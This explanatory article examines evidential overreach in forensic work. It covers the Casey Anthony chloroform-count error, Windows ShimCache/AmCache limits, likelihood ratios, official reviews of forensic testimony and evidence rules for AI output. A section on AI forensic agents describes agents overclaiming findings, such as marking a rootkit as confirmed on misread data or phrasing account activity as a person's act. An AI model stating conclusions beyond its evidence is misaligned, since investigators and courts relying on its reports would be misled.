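# Evidential Overreach in AI Agents That Do Forensic and Investigative Work

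## What investigators infer from artifacts, and when they claim too much

Evidential overreach means stating a conclusion more strongly than the evidence supports. A forensic examiner overreaches by telling a court that only the defendant could have left a mark. A security analyst overreaches by naming a foreign government as the attacker because of one piece of reused code. AI agents, meaning language models that run forensic tools and write up the results, now do some of the same work and can make the same mistake. All of these investigators interpret artifacts, which are records or physical traces such as log entries, file timestamps and fingerprints. An artifact usually establishes something narrow, but the people who commission an investigation want to know who did what, and why.

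The 2011 murder trial of Casey Anthony in Orlando, Florida, shows how wide that gap can be. Anthony's two-year-old daughter, Caylee, had died in 2008, and prosecutors argued that the killing was planned. A report on the browsing history that police recovered from the home computer listed 84 visits to a web page about chloroform, when the correct number was one. Alvarez (2011), who covered the case for the *New York Times*, wrote that the figure of 84 came up repeatedly at trial as a sign of planning.

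The sheriff's office had two reports on the same file. The first, made in August 2008 with a program called NetAnalysis, showed one visit. The second, made in December 2009 with another program, CacheBack, showed 84. In Forensic Focus' *Computer Evidence in the Casey Anthony Trial*, CacheBack's developer, John Bradley, says the State put the second report into evidence during his testimony. He told Alvarez that nobody had mentioned the first report to him.

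After the verdict, Digital Detective, the maker of NetAnalysis, decoded the file by hand. Early versions of Firefox stored their history in a text format called Mork, in which each row holds numbered fields and most fields point to values elsewhere in the file. Digital Detective's *Digital Evidence Discrepancies* reports that the row for the MySpace home page had a visit count of 84 and a last visit at 15:16:13 on March 21, 2008. The row for the chloroform page had a time 21 seconds later, 15:16:34. It had no visit-count field, which in this format means one visit, and its "first visit" and "last visit" fields pointed to the same value. Prosecutors had told the jury of a chloroform visit with the MySpace row's time and count, 15:16:13 and 84. CacheBack had failed to recover the MySpace row, so it probably attached that row's data to the chloroform row. Digital Detective had an interest in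 publishing this because it sells the rival product, but it printed the raw rows, and Bradley also counted one visit after rebuilding his program. He also found that neither program had decoded the whole file.

The jury acquitted Anthony on July 5. Bradley said that he had warned prosecutors in late June and that jurors never received his correction. Prosecutors replied in a statement quoted by The Christian Post that they had disclosed the discrepancy to the defense in good time. The defense questioned the examiner about it in court.

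### The steps from artifact to accusation

Even if the count of 84 had been right, it would have fallen far short of proving premeditated murder. An investigator who bases an accusation on a browser record makes several separate claims, and each needs its own support.

| Claim | What else could explain the artifact | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A record exists and has this content | The tool misread the file | Decoding the raw data; a second tool |
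| A program ran or performed an action | The file was present but nobody started it | Records that Windows makes only when a program runs |
| A particular account was responsible | Another account, or the system itself, started the program | Records that Windows keeps separately for each account |
| A particular person was responsible | Someone else at the keyboard; a stolen password; malware | Work schedules, door logs, cameras, witnesses |
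| The person intended the result | Curiosity, accident, an innocent purpose | Messages, statements, later conduct |

The Anthony evidence was weak on nearly every row of this table. The count was wrong. The browser's action was fairly secure, because Firefox had stored the referring page, a Google search for "how to make chloroform". The user account was harder to establish because the history file lay in unallocated space, the part of a disk that the operating system no longer assigns to any file. A file there has usually lost the folder path that would show whose profile it belonged to. Anthony's mother testified that she had made the searches herself, but the Christian Science Monitor's *Casey Anthony trial* reported that records from the mother's employer ruled this out for the times she had suggested. Those records excluded one possible user of a household computer but did not identify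 who was typing. The page described the use of chloroform in the 1800s, so a single visit fits idle curiosity about as well as it fits a plan.

### What a ShimCache entry establishes

The most common question in computer intrusion investigations is whether a program ran. A Windows record called ShimCache, or the Application Compatibility Cache, has misled many investigators. Windows keeps it so that older programs can work on newer versions of the system. Each entry holds a file's path and the time the file's contents last changed. Current versions keep the latest 1,024 entries and write them to disk only when the machine shuts down or restarts.

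Analysts have long cited a ShimCache entry as proof that a program ran. The forensic analyst Harlan Carvey wrote *Program Execution* (2024) to correct this mistake in one place. Seven months later, his *Program Execution, follow-up* (2025) corrected a new tutorial's claim that Windows creates the entry at the moment a program runs.

A file can enter the ShimCache list without running. Parisi (2015), in *Caching Out*, an article for the security company Mandiant, explained that on several Windows versions of the Vista and Windows 7 generation, a user opening the folder that contains the file can be enough. Those versions also set a flag when a process started, which let an analyst tell whether a listed file had run. For Windows 10 and later, Microsoft's *Guidance for Incident Responders* says that an entry is evidence that a file was present but cannot prove execution, and that its timestamp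 shows neither when the file ran nor when the entry was made. According to Ray (2025), in *ShimCache and AmCache Forensic Analysis 2026*, a value of 1 in the last four bytes of a Windows 10 entry makes execution very likely, but an analyst should not rely on that alone.

Suppose an analyst finds an entry for a password-stealing program with a timestamp of 14:02. The entry supports the claim that Windows registered a file with that name at that path before the last shutdown, and that the file's contents had last changed at 14:02. It does not support the claim that the attacker ran the program at 14:02, because it contains no user name, run count or command line. The file may also have been on a USB stick or a network share.

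Careful reasoning can get more out of the same record. In Parisi's case, ShimCache was the only evidence that an intrusion had begun earlier than anyone had thought. The malware's own timestamps were from 2003 and were no help. But an entry for PSEXESVC.EXE appeared directly below each malware entry. The remote-control tool PsExec creates a new copy of this file on the target machine each time someone uses it, so the file's modification time does show when it ran. Those times fell in 2012 and 2013. Because neighboring entries tend to date from around the same time, Parisi concluded that the malware was "at least present" in 2012 and that the attacker had probably used PsExec to start it. He stated the second conclusion more tentatively because the evidence for it was weaker.

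A related record, AmCache, is even harder to interpret. *Analysis of the AmCache v2* (Lagny, 2019), published by the French government's cybersecurity agency, examines the record version by version and finds that its timestamp does not reliably show when a program ran. Lagny's tests on the oldest form of the record also showed that a missing entry does little to prove that a program never ran. The installer for Wireshark, a network tool, left no entry when she ran it, but several programs that started as a result did. Another program left an entry when it ran from a subfolder of the user's Documents folder, but not when it ran from Documents itself. Experts still disagree about AmCache. Microsoft says that it cannot prove execution, while the security company Kaspersky, on its research site Securelist, calls it "a robust artifact for evidencing execution". Two competent analysts could therefore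 write different findings from the same entry and each cite a respectable source.

The usual remedy is corroboration. Carvey cites a military saying, "One is none, two is one", and recommends reading many records side by side on a timeline. Some records are better evidence of execution than ShimCache. Microsoft describes Prefetch, a set of files that Windows writes to speed up a program's next launch, as generally reliable evidence of execution, although Windows servers do not create it by default. SRUM, a database that tracks how programs use the machine's resources, ties each program to an account. So does the Background Activity Moderator, a Windows service whose entries help to show "who ran the binary", according to Velociraptor's *Evidence Of Execution*. The entries identify only an account, so "who" relies on an unstated inference from the account to a person.

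Corroboration also depends on where the records come from. ShimCache and AmCache both belong to the Windows compatibility system, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between either one and, for instance, a network log.

The difference can cost money. In an investigation of stolen payment cards, Carvey had to report a "window of compromise", the period during which malware could have been collecting card numbers. The malware first arrived about six weeks before the intruder came back and reinstalled it, and those weeks covered the Thanksgiving-to-Christmas shopping season. If he had dated the window from the first arrival, Visa could have fined the retailer for every card processed over the holidays. But antivirus software had quarantined the first copy shortly after it started. The malware also unpacked itself into a new folder each time it ran, and Carvey found no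 such folders from the six weeks. The malware did arrive when the record showed, but reporting that it ran throughout those weeks would have overstated the evidence.

### Source, activity and offense

Forensic scientists faced the same difficulty with blood and glass, and Cook, Evett and colleagues gave it a standard formulation in 1998 by sorting the statements an examiner might address into levels. *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* defines the levels based on their work. Source-level statements concern where a trace came from, such as whether blood at a scene is the defendant's. Activity-level statements concern what somebody did, and offense-level statements concern guilt. At the sub-source level, the examiner says whose DNA was found without saying that it came from blood.

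At every level, the statements come in pairs, one for each side of the dispute. The University of Dundee's *Hierarchy of propositions* pairs "the defendant kicked the claimant" with "the defendant was not present when the claimant was kicked". These statements belong to the activity level because a kick may be lawful. "The defendant assaulted the claimant" belongs to the offense level, which is for the court to decide and which scientists seldom address.

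The steps in the table fit these levels only loosely, because physical evidence has no real counterpart to a user account. Unlike blood, which comes from one body, account activity can come from anyone who knows the password. Whether a history entry came from a given computer's browser is a source question. Whether a program ran, which account ran it, and who was using that account are activity questions, each harder than the last. Intent is an offense question.

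Overreach often happens when an expert answers a question about the source of a trace and the court hears an answer about activity. In *The Importance of Critically Examining the Level of Propositions*, Biedermann and Hicks cite a European guideline that allows source-level opinions only where there is no danger that the court will misread them as statements about the alleged activity. The guideline's example is a large, fresh bloodstain at the point where a burglar broke in, with a suspect who says he has never been in the building. In that case, establishing whose blood it is nearly settles the dispute. If the suspect had lived in the building, the same laboratory result would leave most of the question open. A file on a shared office server is usually closer to the second case.

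### Evidential overreach, error, fabrication and lucky guesses

An investigator overreaches by concluding more than the evidence supports, even if the conclusion is true. This distinguishes overreach from some related faults.

An error is a false statement, and an investigator can make one without overreaching. Genuine records can point to the wrong conclusion, and a finding that matches them will be false but well supported. CacheBack's count of 84 visits was a software error. An examiner who had written "one program gives 84 visits, another gives one, and I have not found out why" would have reported the wrong figure without overreaching. The overreach was presenting 84 as an established fact when the same file contained a contrary report.

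Fabrication means inventing evidence, such as citing a log line that does not exist. Overreach can happen with genuine evidence. Anyone can look up the ShimCache entry, but it doesn't support everything the investigator concluded from it.

A guess that turns out to be right is still an unsupported assertion, which is a definite finding that the evidence supplied does not establish. If an analyst names a culprit from a ShimCache entry, the finding was unsupported even if the culprit later confesses. Such a finding is a fault because nobody reading the report at the time could have told it apart from an equally confident false one, and an analyst who keeps guessing will name an innocent person in another case.

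*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) applies this distinction to the saved records of AI agents, opening with the example of an automated money transfer. An investigator can use the tool log to establish what the agent submitted and what came back. The agent's accompanying explanation is evidence only of what the agent said, so an investigator who cites it as the reason for the transfer claims more than the record supports, even if the explanation is accurate.

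Claims of certainty are the extreme case of overclaiming. *The Trojan Horse of 'Impossibility'* (Kotsoglou and Biedermann, 2026) objects to conclusions in which an examiner declares that the findings could not have arisen in any other way. An international standard for forensic interpretation, ISO 21043-4, now formalizes that kind of conclusion, which the paper calls a normative overreach. *Adding transparency to uncertainty* (Sunde and Franqueira, 2023) reports that digital evidence had been a leading cause of, or a contributing factor in, wrongful convictions in England and Wales over the preceding 15 years. The US National Academy of Sciences had criticized overstated testimony in the older forensic disciplines in 2009.

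### How far a piece of evidence should move a conclusion

To say that a conclusion is too strong, one needs some idea of how strong it ought to be. Probability theory supplies one. Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues (2022), in *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, present Bayes' rule in its odds form, where odds are the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write A for "group A made this malware" and E for the evidence. Then

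P(A | E) / P(not A | E) = [ P(E | A) / P(E | not A) ] × [ P(A) / P(not A) ]

The vertical bar means "given". The last term is the prior odds, or how likely A was before the evidence, and the left-hand side is the posterior odds, or how likely A is after it. The middle term is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if A is true than if its rival is true. A ratio above 1 favors A, a ratio below 1 favors the rival, and a ratio of 1 favors neither.

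Suppose a code fragment appears in 80% of group A's malware and in 10% of everyone else's. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. Suppose also that, before anyone noticed the fragment, group A was 5% likely to be responsible. The prior odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying these odds by 8 gives 8 to 19, so the probability that group A is responsible is now 8/27, or about 30%.

Of 1,000 malware samples, 50 come from group A, and 40 of those contain the fragment. Of the other 950, 95 contain it. Group A therefore wrote 40 of the 135 samples with the fragment. Finding the fragment raises the probability that A wrote a sample about sixfold, from 5% to 30%, but A is still probably not the author. Raising the probability from 5% to 95% would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of 361.

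Several weak pieces of evidence can add up. Three independent fragments, each with a ratio of 8, would have a combined ratio of 512 and make A about 96% likely. But if all three come from one code library that other groups can copy, they aren't independent, and the second and third add almost nothing to the first. The result also depends on the estimate that 10% of other groups use the fragment, which is usually the figure analysts know least about. If 40% used it, a single fragment's ratio would fall to 2 and A would be under 10% likely. Attackers can deliberately raise the share of groups using a fragment by planting a rival's code, known as a false flag.

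A common mistake is to read P(E | A) as P(A | E). In the example, the fragment is 80% likely if A made the malware, and a hurried reader concludes that A is 80% likely to have made it, when the correct figure is 30%. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy, though Hicks and colleagues note that defenders, judges and journalists commit it just as often. People can misread likelihood ratios in the same way. It is correct to say "The fragment is eight times more probable if A made this malware than if someone else did," but wrong to say "It is eight times more probable that A made this malware than that someone else did." Hicks and colleagues advise beginning the sentence with the findings and checking that "if" or "given" applies to the explanation.

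They also have the scientist supply the likelihood ratio and the court supply the prior odds, because the prior odds depend on everything else in the case. One of their examples is an athlete's urine sample whose DNA does not match the athlete but shares many features with the athlete's profile. The scientist can say how probable that result is if the sample came from the athlete's sister, but cannot say from the result alone how probable it is that the sample came from a sister, which depends partly on whether the athlete has a sister. A company's internal investigation often has no court to supply the prior odds, and the same analyst weighs the evidence and names the culprit.

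In these terms, ShimCache is a problem because an entry is quite probable even if the program never ran, and none of the guidance above quantifies that probability. Forensic scientists have likelihood ratios for DNA, glass, drugs and recorded voices. For digital traces, *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) found earlier work only on single measured quantities such as location or distance, and none that inferred something the trace did not directly record. Most digital examiners therefore express the strength of evidence in words such as "likely" or "consistent with", with no published figures to check them against.

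### AI agents as investigators

A language model on its own produces text. An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and reading their results before it answers. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces agents to techniques developed since 2020 that let models look up information and operate software over many steps.

Forensic agents use the same tools as human examiners. *Introducing Protocol SIFT*, by Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, describes a typical setup in which a model has access to more than 200 forensic programs. The analyst types a request such as "Parse the MFT and find persistence mechanisms established on February 10". The MFT is the disk's index of files, and a persistence mechanism is a setting that restarts malware after a reboot. The model then chooses which programs to run and with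 what options.

Such agents now carry out whole investigations. In a 2026 SANS contest, 90 working incident responders tested 123 of them. According to SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026), the winning agent made 773 tool calls across 11 computers and 120 gigabytes of evidence in a single investigation. An earlier prototype had analyzed a compromised machine in under 15 minutes. SANS estimated the equivalent human effort at a week or longer in that announcement but at a day on its results page, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain. One judge who ran the winner on his own test disk reported that it found 119 of 143 signs of compromise.

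The organizers considered fabrication "effectively ruled out" among the entries because the software around the model generally rejected any finding that did not point to a real file or log line. That safeguard does not prevent overreach, because an agent can still misread real data. The fifth-placed agent did this when it marked a rootkit, a kind of malware that hides inside the operating system, as confirmed. It withdrew the claim after rerunning its tools and finding that the apparent rootkit was a side effect of symbol data, the names and addresses that analysis tools use to interpret a computer's memory. Another finalist withdrew four false positives of its own.

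An agent can claim too much through its wording even when its data is sound. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026), a model turned device records into hypotheses such as 'User searched for "interesting car apps" in Chrome'. Of 24 hypotheses that linked a time to an application, the study counted 22 as valid. It measured accuracy, false positives and how many artifacts the model found, but none of these measures shows who was holding the device. The sentence about the Chrome search may be fine if "user" means the account, but a detective or a juror will probably take it to mean a person.

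SANS Institute says that its baseline system, Protocol SIFT, has not been validated for forensic soundness or use in court, and it leaves interpretation to the human investigator. In *From Alert to Evidence*, a SANS research paper from June, Blackard (2026) called the usefulness of language models in forensic work "still uncertain".

Such systems can also be judged by their calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If an agent attaches "90% confident" to 100 findings, about 90 of them should be true; if only 60 are, the agent is overconfident. Calibration is measured across many findings, so it cannot show whether the evidence supported any single one. An agent could also be well calibrated but of little use, for example if it gave every suspect the same 5% probability that group A had before anyone looked at the code.

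An agent abstains when it declines to give a definite answer because the evidence is insufficient. Human examiners can do something similar by reporting a comparison as inconclusive. An agent with only a ShimCache entry from a Windows 10 machine should abstain on whether the program ran, but it can still report that the file was there. Abstaining is a mistake when the records show whether the program ran, for example if the same machine also held a Prefetch file for the program with eight recorded run times.

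## What official reviews found wrong with forensic testimony

In 2005 the US Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the country's forensic laboratories. A committee that included scientists, lawyers and forensic practitioners published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* in 2009. The report covered fingerprints, firearms, hair, fibers, handwriting, bite marks, bloodstains, shoe prints and digital evidence, among other fields. For each field, the committee examined what research supported the conclusions examiners gave in court.

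The committee distinguished between placing a trace in a class and tying it to one source. A shoe print may show the brand and size of a shoe that thousands of people own, but saying that one particular shoe made the print is a much stronger claim. The committee concluded that only analysis of DNA from the cell nucleus had been rigorously shown to connect a trace to one individual consistently and with a high degree of certainty. More broadly, it found that many forensic disciplines "lack a solid foundation in scientific research", according to a NIST announcement reprinted in beSpacific's *Digital Investigation Techniques*.

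DNA analysis came out of biology research laboratories. An analyst compares locations on the genome where people differ, using population surveys that measure how common each variant is. People inherit the variants at these locations almost independently, so the analyst can multiply their frequencies. If one person in ten shared the suspect's variants at each of 13 locations, about one unrelated person in ten trillion would share all of them. Laboratories can still contaminate or mislabel a sample, but the analyst can calculate how strong a correct match is. Fingerprint examiners in 2009 had no comparable figure for how often another person's finger would leave a print that looked as similar. The committee called claims of a zero error rate scientifically implausible and criticized examiners for using terms such as "match" and "consistent with" without an agreed meaning.

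For digital evidence, it instead found that examiners had no agreed certification, their training varied widely, and some agencies treated digital examination as ordinary detective work rather than forensic science.

The committee reviewed research but did not test examiners. It could therefore establish that claims about individual sources lacked support, but not how often fingerprint examiners attribute a print to the wrong finger. Measuring that requires black-box studies, in which researchers give examiners samples of known origin and score the answers.

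### Bullet-lead analysis

The FBI had by then abandoned bullet lead comparison because its examiners concluded too much from good measurements. When a bullet was too damaged to compare with a gun, or the police had no gun, the FBI laboratory could compare the bullet's lead with the lead in a suspect's cartridges. In the technique's final form, examiners measured seven elements in each bullet: arsenic, antimony, tin, copper, bismuth, silver and cadmium. For each element they calculated an average and a range of two standard deviations either side of it. If two bullets' ranges overlapped for all seven elements, the examiner called the bullets analytically indistinguishable.

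Some examiners then told juries that the bullets came from the same batch of lead. Others said they came from the same box, or from boxes packed at the same factory on about the same day.

The FBI asked the Academy's National Research Council to review the method. The council's committee reported in *Forensic Analysis: Weighing Bullet Lead Evidence* (2004) that the instrument and the choice of elements were sound. The overlap rule was fixable, and the committee recommended replacing it with standard statistical tests. The claims about origin were much harder to fix because they relied on each batch of molten lead being uniform and different from every other batch, and on its bullets staying together until somebody bought them.

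The committee found that a batch of lead with one indistinguishable composition could make as few as 12,000 small .22 caliber bullets or as many as 35 million, out of about 9 billion bullets of all kinds produced each year. At 50 bullets to a box, that is between 240 and 700,000 boxes. A single box could also contain bullets from several batches, and nobody had good data on where the boxes went. If a manufacturer shipped much of one batch to the same region, many of a suspect's neighbors could have owned matching ammunition.

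Examiners could say that a match was probable if two bullets came from the same batch, but they had no sound estimate of how probable a match was if the crime bullet came from somebody else's box. The jury needed both probabilities, which together form the likelihood ratio. The committee accepted expert testimony that a match made it more likely that the bullets came from the same volume of lead, but it opposed testimony about boxes, dates of manufacture or the probability that the bullet was the defendant's.

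The FBI stopped performing bullet lead analysis in September 2005. It had used the method in about 2,500 cases since the early 1980s, and prosecutors had introduced the results at trial in fewer than a fifth of them. The bureau still defended the chemistry, but said that neither scientists nor bullet manufacturers could attest to what a match meant. Earlier that year, a New Jersey appeals court had ordered a new trial for Michael Behn, whom a jury had convicted of murder partly on such testimony. In most of the cases, it remained unknown whether a match had pointed to the wrong person, because a bullet contains nothing like DNA that could be tested later to find out.

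### The FBI's review of hair testimony

Hair examiners also worked from real observations. They used a comparison microscope to compare the color, thickness, pigment and other features of a hair from the crime scene with those of a hair from the suspect. This comparison can exclude a suspect or place him in a group of people who might have left the hair. Nobody knew how large that group was, because no survey had established how common each combination of features is.

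Santae Tribble spent more than two decades in prison for a murder in Washington, D.C., after an FBI examiner linked him to a hair in a stocking mask found near the scene. In 2012 a laboratory ran DNA tests on 13 hairs from the stocking and found that none was Tribble's and one came from a dog.

The FBI and the Justice Department then reviewed old cases together with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. They concentrated on work done before 2000, when the FBI began routinely adding DNA tests to hair comparisons. The reviewers looked for three kinds of unsupported statement:

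- that a hair came from one person to the exclusion of all others;
- that a match had a certain probability or rarity, for which no valid statistics existed;
- that the examiner's long experience, for instance thousands of hairs compared with almost no two people's looking alike, showed how reliable the match was.

The reviewers published interim results in April 2015. In 268 trials, an FBI examiner's hair testimony had helped the prosecution, and the examiner had made erroneous statements in 257 of them, or 96%. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and 33 of those cases contained errors. Nine of those 33 defendants had been executed and five had died of other causes. Twenty-six of 28 examiners had made erroneous statements in testimony or laboratory reports.

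The 96% measures how often examiners overstated a hair match, because the reviewers graded transcripts. It includes matches that may have been correct, though people often misread it as the share that were false. An earlier FBI study, reported in 2002, came closer to measuring false matches. It used DNA tests to check 80 pairs of hairs that FBI examiners had already associated under the microscope, and found that 9 pairs, or 11%, came from different people.

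### The PCAST tests and the replies to them

In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers advising the White House, published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. The report proposed two tests for deciding which forensic methods that compare features of two samples belong in court.

A method has foundational validity if studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. Repeatable means the same examiner reaches the same answer again, and reproducible means other examiners reach it too. PCAST required several independent black-box studies for methods that depend on an examiner's judgment.

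Validity as applied concerns the case at hand. The examiner must be able to use the method, which proficiency tests can show, and must have followed it and kept a record. The testimony must also stay within what the studies support, so an examiner who used a valid method perfectly would still fail this standard by claiming certainty. PCAST wrote that without estimates of accuracy, calling two samples similar or even indistinguishable is "scientifically meaningless".

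| Method | PCAST's finding on foundational validity in 2016 |
|---|---|
| DNA from one person, or a simple mixture from two | Valid |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Not valid when an analyst interprets it by judgment; software was valid for some mixtures of up to three people |
| Fingerprints | Valid, but with a substantial false positive rate that juries should hear |
| Firearms | Not yet established; only one suitably designed study existed |
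| Bite marks | Not valid, with poor prospects of becoming so |
| Shoe prints tied to one shoe by wear and damage | Not valid |
| Microscopic hair comparison | The studies the Justice Department relied on did not establish it |

Attorney General Loretta Lynch replied that the Justice Department would not adopt the recommendations on what courts should admit. The FBI objected that PCAST had invented its own criteria and disregarded published research that did not meet them. The firearms examiners' professional association cited decades of studies that PCAST had discounted, and the National District Attorneys Association also attacked the report. PCAST asked its critics for studies it had missed, and said in a January 2017 addendum that their submissions did not change its conclusions.

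In a January 2021 statement, the Justice Department denied that pattern comparison is a branch of measurement science, because examiners compare features visually rather than measuring them. It also denied that one fixed experimental design is the only way to validate a method or estimate its error rate. The second objection has some force, since scientists in other fields combine many imperfect studies. The first seems to support PCAST's position. If a method depends on the examiner's judgment, with no other instrument to calibrate, testing examiners on samples of known origin becomes more important. Experience is a weak substitute for such testing because examiners seldom learn whether their answers in casework were right.

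### What NIST concluded about digital evidence

With funding from Congress, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, began its own reviews of individual forensic disciplines. In its review of bite marks, NIST found no adequate support for three basic premises: that people's front teeth are distinctive enough, that skin records their pattern accurately, and that examiners can interpret the result reliably. NIST also had reservations about DNA evidence, and said in a 2021 draft review of DNA mixtures that laboratories had published too little data for outsiders to judge how reliable their interpretations were.

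The review of computer evidence was the most favorable. *Digital Investigation Techniques* (Lyle, Guttman and colleagues, 2022) concluded that examining digital evidence "rests on a firm foundation based in computer science". Computers have to copy data reliably to work at all, so engineers long ago built in codes that detect and correct copying errors. Cryptographic hashes, short values calculated from a file's contents, show whether a copy has changed. Tests of more than 250 widely used forensic tools found that most worked with only minor anomalies.

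The paper includes several warnings. A tool that recovers deleted data may merge it with unrelated material, much as CacheBack apparently joined the MySpace count to the chloroform page in the Anthony case. A search can miss text in a compressed or encrypted file. The meaning of an artifact can change when the software that creates it is updated, and deliberate tampering may be hard to detect.

This endorsement covers only whether the techniques work. Lyle and colleagues did not assess whether examiners use them properly or how laboratories manage bias. NIST ran a separate exercise in which examiners answered questions about phones and computers, but too few took part for statistically significant results. The review therefore supports the early steps of an investigation, such as recovering a record and reading it correctly, but offers little support for linking a record to a person.

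In one of the review's examples, a ranch hand called Big Jake is suspected of stealing a spotted horse. His phone contains a photo of a similar horse, taken at his brother's farm after the theft, and messages asking a livestock market about selling one. A good tool can establish all of that. But whether Jake took the horse from its stall is an activity question, which needs more casework, according to the review.

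### Why digital errors need different treatment

Lyle and colleagues also argued that an error rate can mislead when applied to forensic software. Fingerprint examiners work with smudged and partial prints, and their mistakes vary from one comparison to the next, so a rate describes these random errors reasonably well. But software errors are mostly systematic. A program gives correct results except under some obscure condition, when it gives a wrong result every time.

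A laboratory could have run CacheBack on a thousand ordinary browser files and calculated a tiny error rate. That rate would have been almost useless for judging its result on a damaged Mork file with a missing field, and rerunning the program on that file would have produced 84 again. Error rates can mislead for hashing too. The chance that two different files accidentally share a hash is practically zero, but a faulty hashing program might fail on nearly every file in one collection and on none in another. An operating system update can also make last year's error rate irrelevant. The paper recommends finding out how a tool can fail and checking for those failures in the case at hand, as Digital Detective did by decoding the raw rows.

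The argument is convincing for tools but doesn't extend to the people who interpret their output. An examiner who reads a ShimCache entry as proof of execution is making a judgment, and researchers could measure how often such judgments are wrong, as they do with fingerprints. AI agents can make both kinds of error. A model may misread one log format every time, and it may also answer the same question differently on two runs, so it needs checks for known failures as well as a measured error rate. In 2022, NIST advised caution with AI tools and said that examiners should verify the results, but this advice mainly concerned software that searches and sorts evidence, not agents that write up conclusions.

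### Limits on what experts may say

Official bodies have responded partly by restricting what examiners may say in testimony. In 2016 Attorney General Loretta Lynch told Justice Department examiners to stop using the phrase "reasonable degree of scientific certainty", which has no scientific definition, unless a judge required it. In 2018 the department began issuing standard testimony language for individual forensic disciplines. Its examiners may not claim a zero error rate, absolute certainty, or an identification to the exclusion of every other source. Its fingerprint examiners may still report a "source identification", meaning that two prints came from the same finger. This wording is more modest than before, but jurors may not notice much difference.

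Some courts have gone further. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court held, by four votes to three, that a firearms examiner should not have testified without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun. The research supported testimony that the marks were consistent or inconsistent with that gun.

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, federal judges may admit expert testimony only if it rests on enough facts and on reliable methods that were reliably applied to the case. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had left these requirements for the jury to weigh, although the judge was supposed to settle them first. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 added to the rule's text that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement. The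 amendment also requires the expert's opinion to reflect a reliable application of the method. The accompanying note includes specific guidance for forensic experts, who should avoid claims of absolute certainty when their method is subjective.

### The proposed rule for AI evidence

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI, but it does not clearly apply when an officer with no technical training types a question into an AI tool and reads the answer to the jury. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule of evidence directly prevents this.

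The federal judiciary's evidence committee, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, drafted Rule 707 to close the gap. The first version, as quoted by Law360, would have let a court admit "machine-generated evidence" without an expert only if it met the requirements of Rule 702. It exempted the output of basic scientific instruments. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting.

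The comments were mixed. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. A few thought there was no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and others said prosecutors were already presenting AI output without experts. Some critics feared the rule would encourage the practice. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied in a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* that "the status quo already allows this".

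In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover only artificial intelligence and to require notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and independent studies showing a low error rate. Under the draft note, judges should ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, what records it keeps, and whether someone else can reproduce or audit its output. An AI agent's saved tool calls would address the question about records, but its developers would still have to show that its conclusions are usually right.

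The committee did not put this version out for comment. Furman wrote that it would first consult technical and legal experts in the fall, partly to learn whether any rule is needed. Eight days after the committee's May meeting, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. In September the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026) sent only one evidence rule forward for final approval, Rule 609, which concerns witnesses' past convictions. The evidence committee met again on October 15 (Brinsa, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, 2026). Rule 707 therefore remains a draft in late 2026, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project.

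Bellin would solve the problem by treating an AI system's statements as hearsay. A witness generally may not repeat what another person said outside court to prove that it is true. Bellin would apply the same rule, with its existing exceptions, to a witness repeating a machine's output. Furman's committee thought the hearsay rule a poor fit because its usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court, which is impossible with a program.

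## Experiments on human examiners: error rates and bias

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a van and sent the FBI an image of a fingerprint from the bag. The FBI's computer searched its files and returned the 20 closest candidates. An examiner concluded that the print belonged to the fourth candidate, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon. A second examiner and a supervisor agreed.

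Spanish police compared the prints themselves and told the FBI in April that the result was negative. The FBI stood by its finding and arrested Mayfield on May 6 as a material witness. On May 19 an independent, court-appointed expert also attributed the print to Mayfield. The same day, Spanish police reported matching it to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left custody the next day, and the government later apologized and paid him $2 million.

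The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the case in 2006. Mayfield's print did resemble the one on the bag, as one would expect when a computer picks the closest matches from hundreds of millions of prints. After studying his clear print, the examiners began to see matching details in the blurred one that were not there, and they explained away the differences. The second examiner already knew what the first had concluded. The examiners learned only later that Mayfield was a convert to Islam who had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute, and the inspector general thought this knowledge contributed to their failure to reconsider after the Spanish police objected.

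A single mistake, like the one in the Mayfield case, cannot show how often fingerprint examiners make such mistakes. After that case, an FBI committee reviewed fingerprint science and recommended testing examiners on prints of known origin, and the FBI paid for a study to do this.

### The fingerprint studies

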